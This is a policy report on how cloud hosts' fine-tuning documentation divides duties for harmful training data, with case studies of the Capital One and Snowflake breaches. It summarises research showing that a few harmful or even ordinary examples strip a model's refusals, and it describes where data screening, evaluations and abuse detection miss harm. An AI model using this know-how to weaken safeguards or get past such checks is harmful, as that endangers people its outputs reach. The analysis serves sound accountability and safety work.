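# Shared responsibility in cloud documentation on customising AI models, and who answers for harmful training data

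## How a hosted model is tuned and where harmful data can be caught

Fine-tuning, or tuning, changes how an existing AI model behaves by training it further on a smaller set of examples. A hospital might tune a general language model to write discharge letters in its house style, or a software firm might tune one to sort support requests. Cloud companies such as Amazon, Microsoft and Google sell tuning as a service, often called "customization". The customer supplies the examples, and the cloud company runs the training on its own computers.

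Some training examples weaken the model's safeguards, meaning its trained tendency to refuse dangerous requests, or teach it harmful behaviour directly. These examples count as harmful training data whether or not the customer intends the result. Cloud companies publish documents that divide safety duties between themselves and their customers, a practice the industry calls shared responsibility. This division largely determines who should catch harmful data and who answers for it if nobody does.

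### The parties and the path of a tuning job

Three parties are involved in producing a tuned model. The model developer, such as OpenAI, Meta or Anthropic, trained the original model. The host owns or operates the computers that run the tuning job and the tuned model. The tuning customer supplies the training data and orders the job. One company can fill two of these roles. For example, OpenAI is both developer and host when a customer tunes a GPT model through OpenAI's own service. With an open-weight model, whose trained parameters anyone can download, a customer with enough hardware can also be the host.

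When the host and the model's developer are separate companies, the developer may see little of the tuning job. In an account of how it protects customer data, Microsoft says its AI platforms run entirely on its own servers, with no runtime connection to the model providers. For one hosting arrangement, it tells customers it might share their contact details and usage volume with the model's publisher.

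A tuning job begins with a file of training examples. In Microsoft's *Customize a model with fine-tuning*, the guide for its Foundry platform (as of May 2026), each line of the file holds one example: an instruction that sets the model's role, a user's message, and the answer the model should learn to give. Microsoft's sample lines train a chatbot to answer factual questions correctly but sarcastically. After the upload, automatic checks confirm that the file has the right format and text encoding and is smaller than 512 MB. The job needs at least ten examples, but Microsoft suggests starting with 50 good ones and recommends hundreds or thousands for a successful result.

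On Bedrock, the equivalent service from Amazon Web Services (AWS), the customer first places the file in Amazon's S3 storage. According to AWS's *Submit a model customization job for fine-tuning* (June 2026 version), the customer then creates a service role (a set of permissions that lets Bedrock read the file), chooses a base model and starts the job. An encryption key and a private network are optional. AWS's *Monitor your model customization job* (2026) divides the job into validation, data processing and training. AWS's *How do I resolve errors when I fine-tune models on Amazon Bedrock?* covers errors such as a badly structured file and a file stored in the wrong region. Format checks of this sort show that the system can read the data, but they don't test whether the answers in it are harmful.

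During training, the system adjusts the model's weights, the numbers that determine its output, to make the supplied answers more probable. Microsoft uses low-rank adaptation (LoRA), which costs less because it trains only a small set of weights. Training takes minutes to hours. After each full pass through the data, or epoch, the system saves a checkpoint, a copy of the model that the customer can deploy. If the customer pauses a job, Microsoft makes a deployable checkpoint only once "safety evaluations are complete".

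Microsoft also gives the customer the model's loss, which falls as the model fits the examples better, and the share of tokens (words or word fragments) that the model predicts correctly. AWS's *Analyze the results of a model customization job* lists loss and a related measure, perplexity. All of these track how closely the model follows the customer's data, so a model that has learned harmful examples thoroughly will score well.

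AWS keeps the finished model in storage it manages and ties to the customer's account. According to AWS's *CreateModelCustomizationJob*, the model "will be ready to use" once the job completes successfully. On Microsoft's platform, staff with an ordinary user role may train a model, but only those with an owner role may deploy it. For OpenAI models, the customer can also switch on automatic deployment, which releases the model as soon as training succeeds. The customer's applications can then send it prompts and receive its outputs. The customer can tune the model again, so one model may carry the effects of several data files.

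### How a small set of examples weakens safeguards

Before release, developers train their models to refuse harmful requests. The models retain what they learned about dangerous subjects in earlier training, and later tuning can undo the refusals. Research on this problem usually starts from an experiment by Qi, Zeng and colleagues (2023), in *Fine-tuning Aligned Language Models Compromises Safety*. They tuned GPT-3.5 Turbo through OpenAI's paid service and Llama-2-7b-Chat, an open-weight model from Meta, with Meta's published method. They then tested the models on 330 harmful instructions, 30 in each of 11 categories that OpenAI's or Meta's usage policies prohibit. GPT-4 graded every answer from 1 to 5, and the harmfulness rate is the share of answers that received the worst grade.

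Training GPT-3.5 Turbo on ten harmful examples for five epochs, which cost less than $0.20, raised its harmfulness rate from 1.8% to 88.8%. Llama's rate rose from 0.3% to 50.0% with ten examples and to 80.0% with a hundred. The training examples and the test instructions did not overlap, so the models had become more likely to comply with harmful requests in general. As far as the researchers knew, the jobs triggered none of OpenAI's safety measures for tuning. Microsoft's May 2026 guide tells customers that ten examples are too few to noticeably influence a model's responses. That may be true when teaching a style or a task, which is what the guide covers, but in the 2023 tests ten examples were enough to weaken refusals in both models.

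The damage can also be accidental. Qi and colleagues tuned the same models for one epoch on Alpaca and Dolly, two public collections of everyday instructions and answers. GPT-3.5 Turbo's harmfulness rate went from 5.5% to 31.8% with Alpaca and from 4.5% to 23.9% with Dolly, and Llama's rose by between 11 and 16 points. (The starting rates differ because each dataset came with its own standing instruction to the model.) Part of the reason lies in what tuning optimises. For *m* examples, the procedure looks for the change in weights Δθ that solves

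$$\min_{\Delta\theta} \sum_{i=1}^{m} -\log p(a_i \mid s_i, u_i;\ \theta + \Delta\theta)$$

where *s* is the standing instruction, *u* the user's message, *a* the supplied answer and θ the model's existing weights. The sum rewards the model for reproducing the customer's answers. It contains no term for continuing to refuse, so refusals survive only if the change in weights happens to leave them intact.

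Real customer files may contain a few harmful examples among many ordinary ones, and later experiments use similar mixtures. Yi, Li and colleagues (2025), in *SafeGrad*, tuned Google's Gemma-3-4B on 1,000 examples, mostly film reviews to be classified as positive or negative. When 5% of the examples were harmful, the tuned model gave unsafe answers to 34.9% of harmful prompts, rising to 51.0% when 10% were harmful. Its accuracy on the reviews stayed at about 94% in both cases, so a customer who tested only the intended task would not have noticed the problem.

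The developer's earlier safety training also affects how far harmful data changes a model's behaviour. In *Safety-Aligned Weights Are Not Enough*, Ham, Choi and colleagues (2025) tuned Llama3-8B on school mathematics problems mixed with harmful examples. After safety training on 10,000 examples, the model's rate of unsafe answers was 2.2% with no harmful data, 16.2% when a tenth of the data was harmful and 57.3% when three tenths was. After safety training on only 1,000 examples, the rate was 48.1% when a tenth of the data was harmful.

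*When Safety Routing Breaks* (Guo, Chen and colleagues, 2026), the most recent of these experiments, again uses harmless data. After tuning on 100 ordinary Alpaca examples, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct complied with 75.4% of harmful requests, up from 6.2%. This was full tuning, which changes every weight, and the recipe was fairly harsh, since the model's score on a standard test of general knowledge also fell from 68.6% to 55.0%. The LoRA results are more relevant to Microsoft's service. With LoRA, compliance was 2.4% after 100 examples. After 5,000 it was 44.8%, while the knowledge score had fallen only to 65.3%. These results suggest that a small LoRA job on harmless data is fairly safe and a large one may not be, although a second model, Qwen2.5-7B, reached only 9.1% compliance after 5,000 examples.

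Guo and colleagues trace the failure to the model's last layers. In their account, the tuned model still detects that a request is harmful, but those layers, which should turn this into a refusal, now favour compliance. Copying the final-layer state of the safety-trained model into the tuned one restored 96.9% of the preference for refusal. After a 100-example tuning job, ten safety examples were enough to bring compliance back to 0%. They tested only mid-sized open-weight models, in English, so it is unclear whether the largest hosted models fail the same way.

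Tuning does not always make a model less safe. *Benchmarking the Safety of Large Language Models for Robotic Health Attendant Control* (2026) compares 14 medically tuned models with their general-purpose counterparts. Seven of the tuned models violated safety rules less often, and the average difference was not statistically significant. Even within the MedGemma line, the smaller version did worse than its counterpart and the larger version did better. A host or customer therefore cannot reliably predict how a tuning job will affect safety without measuring it.

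### Three points at which a check can act

A check can act on the data before training, on the finished model before release, or on prompts and outputs once the model is in use. The November 2025 version of Microsoft's *Safety evaluation for fine-tuning (preview)* describes automatic checks of the first two kinds for GPT-4o, GPT-4o-mini and GPT-4, with thresholds that customers cannot change.

The first check is screening the training data. Microsoft screens for violent, sexual, hateful or unfair, and self-harm content. If it finds such content above a set severity, the job fails, and Microsoft tells the customer which categories were responsible and does not charge for the job. Only screening can remove harmful data before the model learns from it. It works best on overtly harmful text, though detection tools differ widely in how much of that text they flag. *From Parameter Dynamics to Risk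 Scoring* (2026) identifies a limit that better detectors of harmful text would not remove, because harmless-looking examples can pass through them and still degrade the model's safety.

Screening can also stop legitimate work. In *RAI checks when training a fine-tuned model in Azure AI*, a post on Microsoft's support forum, Ayala (2025) reported that a data check had rejected a fine-tuning job over violent content. The examples were essential because the model was meant to be a classifier. A screening tool processes the text of an example without direct information about its purpose. Screening also requires someone to inspect customer data, which Qi and colleagues list as a drawback for privacy and intellectual property.

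Testing the finished model can catch accidental damage that screening misses, because it measures the result of tuning, whatever the cause. Microsoft simulates conversations with the tuned model and blocks deployment if harmful answers exceed an acceptable rate. Such a test can detect only the kinds of harm it covers, and Microsoft's covers the same four categories as its data check. In the 2023 experiment, the harmless datasets did the most consistent damage in malware, economic harm, fraud and political campaigning, none of which is among those four. Those results concern older models, but they show that a model can keep its safeguards in one area and lose them in another.

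Test results can also change when the data stay the same. In a thread on OpenAI's developer forum, *Fine tuned model failing on safety evals*, a customer described a dataset that had earlier produced a passing model but now produced a failing one with the same settings. According to a reply, OpenAI had issued an update to prevent this from happening again. Even when a failing result is correct, the customer still has to work out which examples caused it.

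Hosts often check the tuned model's prompts and outputs as part of abuse detection. These checks can stop a harmful answer that both earlier checks missed, and they continue for as long as the host runs the model. However, they have to succeed on each exchange separately, because the weakened model stays in service. They also don't cover an open-weight model that a customer runs on its own machines, because the original host doesn't see those prompts. Some customers can adjust these filters too. Ayala's organisation already had Microsoft's approval to modify them, and asked whether the same permission could extend to the check on training data.

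### Public accountability and four questions for a document

Researchers disagree about who should do this work. *SafeTune* (2026), a software library for finding and repairing lost safeguards, is intended for the developer who did the tuning (the tuning customer, in this report's terms), as "the party best positioned to measure and repair the resulting drift". Yi and colleagues assign the work to the service provider, because it runs the job and delivers the tuned model's answers. Qi and colleagues want companies that sell tuning to add protections and audit tuned models, and customers to invest in safety as heavily as the original developer did. They also doubted in 2023 that anyone would be liable under the law of the time, since tuning may break the causal link between the original developer and the harm.

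An organisation can be well placed to perform a duty without being accountable for it. Mark Bovens, in *Analysing and Assessing Accountability* (2007), defines accountability as a relationship in which an actor is obliged to explain and justify its conduct to a forum, such as a court, a parliament, an auditor or a journalist. The forum can ask questions and pass judgement, and the actor may face consequences. These can be informal, such as bad publicity, but Bovens holds that without the possibility of consequences an actor is only providing information. He therefore does not treat transparency as sufficient, since a company can publish a great deal without submitting to anyone's scrutiny.

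Bovens wrote about public bodies, chiefly those of the European Union, so applying his definition to cloud companies extends it modestly. His actors include organisations as well as individuals, and he accepts that an obligation can arise from a contract or a voluntary undertaking. The forum is harder to identify. In an earlier chapter, Bovens (2005) allowed that it could be the general public, but the 2007 article requires an account directed at a specific forum. For a tuned model, the plausible candidates are customers, regulators, courts and independent researchers. Bovens also describes a "problem of many hands", in which outsiders cannot tell who contributed what to an outcome. A model that passes from developer to host to customer fits that description closely.

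On this basis, a party is publicly accountable for a duty when a public document uses binding words to name that party as the one that performs it, outsiders have some way to check, and failure has some consequence. Four questions test whether a document meets this standard.

1. Who is named as acting? Technical writing often leaves this vague. Microsoft's safety evaluation page contains the phrase "your data is evaluated", and it is the introduction, where Microsoft writes that "we have implemented" the checks, that identifies the host as the actor.
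2. Does the text cover training data, or only prompts and outputs? A commitment to filter outputs is a commitment at the third point alone, and a host can keep it in full without ever looking at a training file.
3. Does it say that the party "does" act, or that it "may"? A host that reserves a right to inspect data has accepted no obligation to use it.
4. Can outsiders check, and what follows a failure? Microsoft's page describes its thresholds as predefined, and the service keeps only the final verdict on whether a model is deployable. The failures it deals with are those of the customer's data or model. If the check itself misses something, any consequence for the host would have to come from a contract, a regulator, a court or public criticism.

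## Where shared responsibility came from and what it assumes

An organisation with its own data centre has to secure everything in it, from the door locks to the passwords. If it rents computers from a cloud company instead, it no longer controls the building or the hardware, so someone has to decide who secures what. *It's time for 'shared responsibility' to evolve. Here's why*, an essay making Google's case for reform, dates shared responsibility to the earliest days of cloud computing.

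AWS's *Shared Responsibility Model* divides security duties between AWS and the customer. AWS is responsible for "security of the cloud", which covers the buildings, hardware, networks and software that run its services. The customer is responsible for "security in the cloud", which covers its own data, applications and settings. Both have some duties, such as patching, at different layers. AWS patches its own infrastructure, and the customer patches the operating system and programs on a machine it rents.

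The division also helps with audits, because customers can use AWS's compliance documents when they check their own controls. AWS's *Security, Guardrails, and Observability in Amazon Bedrock* applies the same two phrases to its AI service and adds that third-party auditors regularly test AWS's side. These auditors check the infrastructure, not the content that customers place on it.

### How the line moves with the service

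The customer's share depends on what it rents. The table below follows the categories in Google Cloud's *Shared responsibility shared fate*.

| Kind of service | Google's examples | Host's share | Customer's share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rented machines and storage ("infrastructure as a service") | Compute Engine, Cloud Storage | Physical security and underlying infrastructure | Most security duties |
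| Managed platforms ("platform as a service") | App Engine, BigQuery | More controls than for rented machines, with application controls and access management shared | Data security and protection of its own devices, plus its part of the shared controls |
| Finished applications ("software as a service") | Google Workspace | Most security duties | Access controls and the data it chooses to store |

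Suppose a clinic keeps patient letters in an S3 bucket, a container for files on Amazon's storage service, and an employee makes it readable by anyone on the internet. AWS runs the hardware, the operating system and the storage platform. The clinic chooses the encryption options and sets the permissions. AWS's systems worked as designed, so under this division of responsibility the leak is the clinic's failure. If a fault in AWS's storage software had exposed a bucket the clinic had set to private, the failure would have been AWS's.

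If the clinic had run its own file server on a rented machine, it would also have had to patch the operating system and configure the firewall. If it had used a finished application, the host would have done nearly all of this, but the clinic would still have decided who could open the letters. Microsoft's *Shared responsibility in the cloud* says that, whatever the service, the customer remains responsible for its data, endpoints (devices such as laptops), accounts and access management.

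The categories vary between providers and have changed over time. The March 2019 version of AWS's *Shared Responsibility Model* grouped S3 with rented machines and left all the necessary security configuration to the customer. AWS now calls S3 an "abstracted" service, while Google still lists its equivalent, Cloud Storage, as infrastructure. The customer sets the permissions under every one of these classifications. Training files for Bedrock are also stored in S3, so the customer is already responsible for stopping strangers from reading or altering them.

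### Why duties follow control and knowledge

The division assumes that whoever controls a component and knows most about it is best placed to protect it. Microsoft ties customers' duties to the components they control. Google describes customers as the experts on their own confidential data and legal obligations. A host may not know whether a public bucket holds a sales brochure or medical records, but the customer does. The customer cannot inspect the host's data centre. ITPro's *Shared fate vs shared responsibility* describes these limits as a lack of oversight in both directions.

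Microsoft also argues that moving duties to the host can improve security. Organisations that run their own data centres often lack the staff or money to carry out all their duties, and a host can take over much of the daily work.

Critics answer that the host controls more than the division of responsibility reflects, because it designs the settings that customers get wrong. Google accepts much of the factual basis for this, writing that misconfiguration directly causes most cloud security breaches, that every service has different options, and that customers can find it hard to work out which configuration is best. In an August 2019 letter quoted in Finextra's *US lawmakers intensify questioning over Capital One data breach* (2019), US senator Ron Wyden argued that if several organisations make similar errors, it is time to ask whether the technology needs to be safer and whether its maker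 shares responsibility for the breaches.

Hosts reply that customers need the freedom to configure their storage. AWS presents flexibility and customer control as benefits of dividing responsibility, and some buckets ought to be public, such as those holding a website's images. This is a good reason to let customers change a setting but a weaker one for an unsafe default, since a host can make every bucket private at first and still let the customer open it. Hosts also reply that a particular breach began with the customer's own mistake, as Amazon told Wyden.

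### How blame fell in two breaches

Wyden's letter concerned Capital One, a bank that rented servers from AWS. According to CIO Dive, an attacker used server-side request forgery to obtain the information of 106 million people in the United States and Canada. In this technique, the attacker tricks a server into sending requests to systems that outsiders can't reach directly.

In October 2019 Senators Ron Wyden and Elizabeth Warren asked the Federal Trade Commission, the US consumer protection regulator, to investigate Amazon. In *Wyden and Warren to FTC*, published by Wyden's office, they argued that Amazon knew or should have known of the weakness, that its competitors had dealt with it years earlier, and that Amazon therefore "shares some responsibility" for the theft. CRN's *Senators Urge FTC Probe On 'Defective' AWS Cloud Services* quotes an AWS spokesperson calling the letter "baseless".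 In The Hill's *Democrats call on FTC to investigate security of Amazon servers*, the spokesperson said that the attacker had first exploited a misconfigured Capital One firewall, and that the disputed technique was one of many later steps, for which other methods could have worked equally well.

The Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), which supervises US national banks, fined Capital One, the cloud customer, $80 million. The OCC (2020) faulted the bank for moving to the public cloud without effective risk assessment and for failing to correct the problems promptly. According to an Associated Press report in Fortune, *Capital One is fined $80 million for huge data breach* (2020), the bank's internal audit had also missed "numerous weaknesses" in its management of the cloud. The fine doesn't show that Amazon was blameless, because the OCC was judging a bank's conduct under banking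 rules.

The consumers whose data the attacker took sued both Capital One and Amazon. In September 2020 a federal judge in Virginia rejected most of the companies' arguments for ending the case early, even though Amazon had only an indirect relationship with those consumers (Bloomberg Law, *Amazon Can't Avoid Consumer Claims From Capital One Cloud Hack*, 2020). Mealey's (2020) reports that claims of negligence, unjust enrichment and breach of contract survived in part or in full against both companies. The ruling did not decide whether the claims were correct.

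The second case involves Snowflake, a company that stores and processes data in the cloud. In 2024 an attacker broke into the accounts of about 165 of its customers. According to SecurityWeek, the Google-owned security firm Mandiant found that the attacker had used customers' login details, which malware had stolen from computers outside Snowflake. Mandiant found no evidence of a breach of Snowflake's own systems. The affected accounts lacked multi-factor authentication (MFA), a second login step such as a code sent to a phone. Computer Weekly treated the findings as vindicating Snowflake, and on a strict reading of the division of responsibility they do, because the passwords and account settings belonged to the customers.

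In its *Transfer Order* (2024), the Judicial Panel on Multidistrict Litigation, which groups related federal lawsuits, wrote that there were "unresolved questions" about the limits of Snowflake's shared responsibility model and how the company had put it into practice. The panel sent the Snowflake cases to a single judge in Montana. The suits allege that the thefts exposed the data of more than 500 million people, and at least 20 of the suits name both Snowflake and one of its customers.

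Some customers have since paid settlements, which Bloomberg Law's *Advance Auto, Neiman Marcus Settle Snowflake Data Breach Suits* (2025) puts at $10 million for the car parts retailer Advance Auto Parts and $3.5 million for the department store group Neiman Marcus. In December 2025 the U.S. District Court for the District of Montana's *Order Granting Joint Motion to Dismiss Claims by Advance Auto Plaintiffs* (2025) ended those plaintiffs' claims against Snowflake, at the request of both sides. However, Grande's *Snowflake, Clients Can't Escape MDL Over Cloud Data Breach* (2025) reports that the judge had already refused in October to release Snowflake, Ticketmaster or LendingTree from consumers' claims, which include negligence.

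A separate suit by Snowflake's investors disputes that customers were in control of security. According to The D&O Diary's *Cybersecurity Related Securities Suit Hits Cloud Data Storage Company* (2026), the complaint alleges that "roadblocks" in Snowflake's system limited the use of MFA. It accuses the company of giving the false impression that customers were handling security when they had not been able to. These are allegations, but they point to a weakness in any list of duties, which can assign a task to a party that lacks the means to do it.

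Snowflake then took over part of the decision. It made MFA the default for new accounts from October 2024, and in December 2024 it announced that it would block password-only logins by November 2025. The change has taken longer, and *Planning for the deprecation of single-factor password sign-ins* now puts the last stage, which covers all users, between August and October 2026. Snowflake says it last revised the timetable because customers complained about complexity. A host can evidently choose to make a safeguard compulsory, although customers who find it inconvenient may slow the change.

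The Cloud Security Alliance, an industry body, concludes in *Unpacking the 2024 Snowflake Data Breach* (2025) that customers must understand and carry out their share, and that vendors must make the easiest way of using a service a safe one. It recommends designing data stores on the assumption that users will probably not switch on the second login step. This goes further than the original division, which holds customers responsible for their own failure to act.

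### Google's "shared fate"

Google has used a similar argument to revise the whole idea. It writes that shared responsibility "stops short" of helping customers achieve better security, and it offers "shared fate" instead, a continuing partnership in which the host helps customers do their part. This includes secure default settings and blueprints, which are ready-made configurations with Google's security recommendations switched on. Google also offers products that monitor for threats or let a customer apply one policy across all its projects.

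Insurance is the part that comes closest to the name. Google's Risk Protection Program, which the page lists as in preview, measures how well a customer has secured its systems. The customer can send the results to Munich Re or Allianz for a quote on cyberattack insurance. As Google describes it, the customer buys cover from the insurer, and Google does not offer to bear the loss itself.

Google blames misconfigurations for most breaches, and the blueprints and defaults in shared fate address them. In the same document, Google writes that customers always remain responsible for their data and access policies. The security company Intruder, in *Google Cloud Security*, is therefore right that the formal division of responsibility has not changed, but it undersells the blueprints and defaults when it dismisses shared fate as "just an assertion" that Google intends to take security seriously.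 Shared fate assumes that customers want to perform their duties and makes it easier for them to do so.

### The customer as protected party or as threat

In both breaches the attacker was an outsider. Krebs (2026), in *Canadian Man Pleads Guilty in Snowflake Extortions*, reports that in August 2026 a 26-year-old man admitted to the Snowflake campaign. The customers had not wanted the thefts, and they bore much of the harm through fines, settlements, extortion payments and damaged reputations. They were responsible for protecting something they already had good reason to protect, even if some of them did it badly.

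A tuning customer may instead want a model to write malware or fraudulent messages, and can order a tuning job to remove its refusals. The experiment by Qi and colleagues showed that this can be cheap. Making this customer responsible for the training data doesn't prevent the harm, because the customer intends it. Ordinary security controls don't help either. The customer has a valid account, so permissions and MFA let it in, and encryption protects harmful training files just as it protects legitimate ones.

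The phrase "responsible for your data" also changes meaning when a host applies it to tuning. In cloud security it means protecting data from people who should not see or alter it, so AWS's list of the customer's duties for stored data covers encryption, classification and permissions. None of these duties protects people from harmful data, and a customer could perform them all and still produce a dangerous model. A reader may nonetheless take the phrase to cover the content of the training file, although the division of responsibility it comes from never dealt with that question.

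Attempts to adapt the division to AI don't fully close this gap. An article by ShanShan Pa for ISACA, an association of IT governance professionals, compares the model developer to a car manufacturer, the AI platform to a dealership or rental company, and the customer to the driver. Pa says the customer must use the AI responsibly and make sure that any training data they supply complies with intellectual property and privacy law. Pa also expects platforms to filter content and monitor use to prevent misuse. The comparison works for a customer who sends prompts to a finished model, but a customer who tunes a model is closer to someone who alters a car's brakes in the rental company's own workshop, which gives the company some reason to check the work.

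Hosts can also deal with hostile customers through acceptable use policies, which forbid certain conduct and apply alongside the division of security responsibilities. *Google Cloud's Approach to Trust in Artificial Intelligence* (Kaganovich, Kanungo and Hanssen, 2024) refers to one such policy for Google's cloud and another for generative AI. How far a policy covers training files, and whether it commits the host to checking them, depends on its wording.

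Who bears the losses also differs, though only in degree. A model tuned for fraud harms the people it deceives, who have no contract with the customer, the host or the developer, but the data breaches harmed outsiders too. The lack of a contract does not automatically bar a claim. Parents and students in Los Angeles, for example, have won permission to pursue negligence claims against Snowflake over data stolen from their school district, according to Bloomberg Law's *Snowflake Loses Two More Bids to Dismiss Data Breach Plaintiffs* (2025). In an earlier case about a file transfer product, a California court found it plausible that the cloud company Accellion owed consumers a duty of care, as Inside Class Actions reports in *California Federal Court Finds Plaintiffs Plausibly Alleged That Cloud Solution Company Owed Consumers Duty of Care* (2024).

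Even so, the victims of a data breach can often learn which organisation lost their data, because many laws require it to notify them. But someone deceived by a fraudulent message may never find out that a tuned model wrote it, let alone which host ran the tuning job. A malicious customer may also be anonymous or unable to pay, in which case the prospect of loss gives them much less reason to take care than it gives an ordinary cloud customer.

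For many customers who tune models, the original assumptions still hold reasonably well. A firm that trains a support chatbot on old customer emails may include abusive messages by accident, and it would want to know. Kaganovich and colleagues describe how, as of October 2024, Google Cloud customers could use its text moderation service to scan a whole set of training data for harmful categories. The customer has to decide to run the scan, though, and the Snowflake case suggests that many customers will leave an optional safeguard off. This is an argument for the kind of secure default that shared fate is meant to provide.

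The assumptions also fit cases where a third party poisons a customer's data by slipping harmful examples into the training file. If strangers had been able to write to the clinic's bucket as well as read from it, one of them could have poisoned any training file inside. In such cases the customer is a victim, and the older duties of access control and monitoring protect both the clinic and the people who later use its model.

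A careless firm, a firm whose data was poisoned and a malicious firm could all upload the same harmful examples, so the host may not be able to tell which kind of customer sent them. An optional scan helps the first two if they use it, but only a check that customers cannot switch off might stop a malicious firm.

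## Amazon's documentation for Bedrock, SageMaker and Nova

An error message is the clearest sign that AWS screens training data for harmful content. The message mentions automated tests and one developer's licence terms, but does not list what the tests check for. AWS's pages on abuse detection cover prompts and outputs rather than training data, and its planning advice treats training data mainly as a privacy and licensing matter.

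AWS offers tuning through two services. Bedrock runs the training for the customer, while SageMaker AI lets customers run their own training jobs on rented machines. Both can customise Nova, a family of models that Amazon develops as well as hosts. Bedrock also tunes models from other developers, including Meta's Llama.

### Advice on training data

AWS's *AI Security Scoping Matrix* is a planning guide that sorts uses of generative AI into five scopes by how much of the model and its data the customer owns. An employee's use of a public chatbot is in Scope 1, and training a model from scratch is in Scope 5. Tuning an existing model is in Scope 4. AWS's example is a model tuned on medical language to summarise patient records in the style doctors expect.

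AWS's advice for Scope 4 focuses on the risk that training data might leak, because a model has no access controls over what it has learned. AWS advises customers to avoid sensitive data such as personal information, classify the tuned model at the level of the most sensitive data used to train it, and let only people authorised for that level send it prompts. It suggests leaving personal data out of the model and having the application look it up when a question arrives.

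AWS also warns that if someone uses their right under EU data protection law to have their data deleted, the only fully effective remedy is to remove the data from the training set and train a new version of the model, which can be very costly. It tells customers to check both the host's and the model developer's terms on licences.

The matrix does not mention harmful content in training data. Its closest advice is for customers in Scopes 3 to 5 to consider "both AI safety and data security risks". The passage then discusses prompt injection, in which an attacker uses crafted text to manipulate a model's responses. It recommends access controls, filtering data before it reaches the model, and Bedrock Guardrails, a set of filters that customers configure themselves. Following this advice would raise few concerns about Alpaca and Dolly, the everyday datasets that weakened refusals in the experiment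 by Qi and colleagues.

On the first of the four questions, the matrix assigns action to the customer. On the second, it covers training data, but only for confidentiality and licensing. Because it is guidance, it doesn't commit AWS to any check or set a consequence for failure.

In the Bedrock user guide, *Configuration and vulnerability analysis in Amazon Bedrock* (May 2026 version) has only two sentences. They describe configuration and IT controls as a shared responsibility and link to AWS's older, general model for cloud security.

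AWS's *Responsible use*, a page for the first version of Nova (September 2026), extends shared responsibility to building "safety, security, and trust measures". But AWS divides this work less precisely than it divides the patching of a rented machine. It lists its own guidelines for developing Nova, which include moderating content that promotes violence, self-harm or malware. It tells customers to evaluate outputs, and to add human oversight and testing if the model contributes to consequential decisions. The page doesn't assign anyone to check a customer's training examples.

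### Abuse detection on Bedrock and Nova Forge

AWS's *Amazon Bedrock abuse detection* (October 2026, in the documentation for AWS's European Sovereign Cloud) begins by making customers responsible for the data they put into Bedrock and the content they generate with it. That data probably includes training files. But the page never mentions tuning, and the checks it describes in any detail concern the use of models. For certain OpenAI and Anthropic models, for example, AWS keeps some or all prompts and outputs for a limited time so that automated systems can look for abuse.

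AWS has a separate page for Nova Forge, a service companies use to build custom versions of Nova. VentureBeat reports that customers can add their own data without fear that the model will forget its previous training. The report doesn't settle whether the model will still refuse harmful requests. Guo and colleagues found that a tuned model can keep most of its knowledge and still lose many of its refusals.

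AWS's *Deployment of Amazon Nova Forge Models in Amazon SageMaker Inference abuse detection* (April 2026) describes abuse detection for models that customers have deployed on SageMaker Inference, which runs models and returns their answers. Classifiers examine user inputs and model outputs, and assign each a type of harm and a level of confidence. The process is automated, with no human review. Like the Bedrock page, this page covers the model in use, not the data that trained it.

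The table compares the verbs on the two pages. CSAM stands for child sexual abuse material.

| Step | Bedrock, October 2026 | Nova Forge, April 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Detecting violations in general | "may use" automated mechanisms | "implements" automated mechanisms, but "may run" the classifiers |
| Detecting apparent CSAM | "uses" automated mechanisms | "may use" automated mechanisms |
| Blocking a request with apparent CSAM | "may block" (image inputs or outputs) | "will block" (image inputs) |
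| Reporting CSAM to the authorities | "may" | "may" |
| Asking the customer to explain a possible violation | "may" | "may" |
| Suspending the customer's access | "may" | "may" |

In the Bedrock documentation, AWS says that it looks for CSAM but only reserves the right to look for other abuse. In the Nova Forge documentation, the search for CSAM is optional, and the general commitment is firm in one sentence and optional in another. These differences may come from loose drafting rather than from differences in what AWS does. But customers and regulators can rely only on the wording, which on these pages rarely commits AWS to a particular check.

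The AWS security blog post *Designing trust and safety into Amazon Bedrock powered applications* uses weaker wording still, stating that Bedrock "might implement" automated abuse detection. It also explains that customers who receive an abuse report from AWS should acknowledge it within 24 hours, investigate, fix the problem and tell AWS what they found. AWS supplies a small sample of prompt identifiers to start from. Bedrock's logging is off by default, so customers who never switched it on will have little else to examine.

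This procedure suits an application that one of its users has abused. It is less helpful when the cause is a tuning job, because the prompts show the harmful answer but not the training examples that caused it. AWS tells customers to consider root causes, but the fixes it suggests are updating safeguards, acting against abusive users and redesigning features. It doesn't mention reviewing the training file.

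AWS's *This content has been blocked by our content filters on Amazon Bedrock* attributes refusals and blocked content to three layers: the developer's safety training, the developer's acceptable use policy and Bedrock's own abuse detection. Harmful tuning damages the safety training directly. The policy still applies, but it can't stop an answer by itself. If the model is badly damaged, only abuse detection, which AWS says it "may" use, can still block a harmful answer.

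### Approved exceptions to Nova's moderation

Some customers can also loosen the controls on Nova. *Amazon Nova now supports the customization of content moderation settings* (AWS, 2025) lists safety, sensitive content, fairness and security as the areas they can adjust. Customers need an approved business use and must apply through an AWS account manager. They cannot change some controls, such as those that prevent harm to children and preserve privacy. The option applied to Nova Lite and Nova Pro in one US region.

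There are good reasons for such an exception. AWS cites police analysts who read threats and healthcare workers who process crisis intervention notes, and acknowledges that safety mechanisms can't distinguish malicious intent from a legitimate business need. During approval, someone at AWS considers the customer's purpose, which is information an automated filter lacks. Approval also gives legitimate customers an alternative to tuning the model to stop refusing.

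The announcement covers processing and generating sensitive content. It does not mention training data or specify whether an approved customer may tune Nova on material that the standard settings would moderate. Ayala's organisation faced the same uncertainty at Microsoft.

### The error message about Anthropic's terms

AWS's *Troubleshooting model customization issues* (August 2026 version) lists the errors that can stop a tuning job. Most concern permissions, file formats and length limits. One, under a heading about third parties' licence terms and policies, is a message that "automated tests flagged this fine-tuning job" for material "potentially inconsistent with Anthropic's third-party license terms". AWS advises the customer to make sure the training dataset contains nothing inconsistent with Anthropic's usage policies, and to contact support if the error persists.

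This is good evidence that AWS checks the content of training data, or did when it wrote the message. A correctly formatted file could still fail the check. The reference to the training dataset suggests that AWS screens the data rather than testing the finished model, although it doesn't specify when the tests run. The page also gives no way to turn them off, so this may be a compulsory check that could stop a malicious customer.

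A customer who read only AWS's help article on tuning errors would not learn that the data's content could cause a failure, because for failed jobs the article only links to the troubleshooting page.

The message doesn't include the categories of harm, the severity that triggers a flag or whether one bad example among thousands is enough, so an outsider has little basis for judging the check. Microsoft at least tells the customer which categories caused a failure. An AWS customer whose data was poisoned learns that something in the file may be wrong, but gets no help from the message in finding it.

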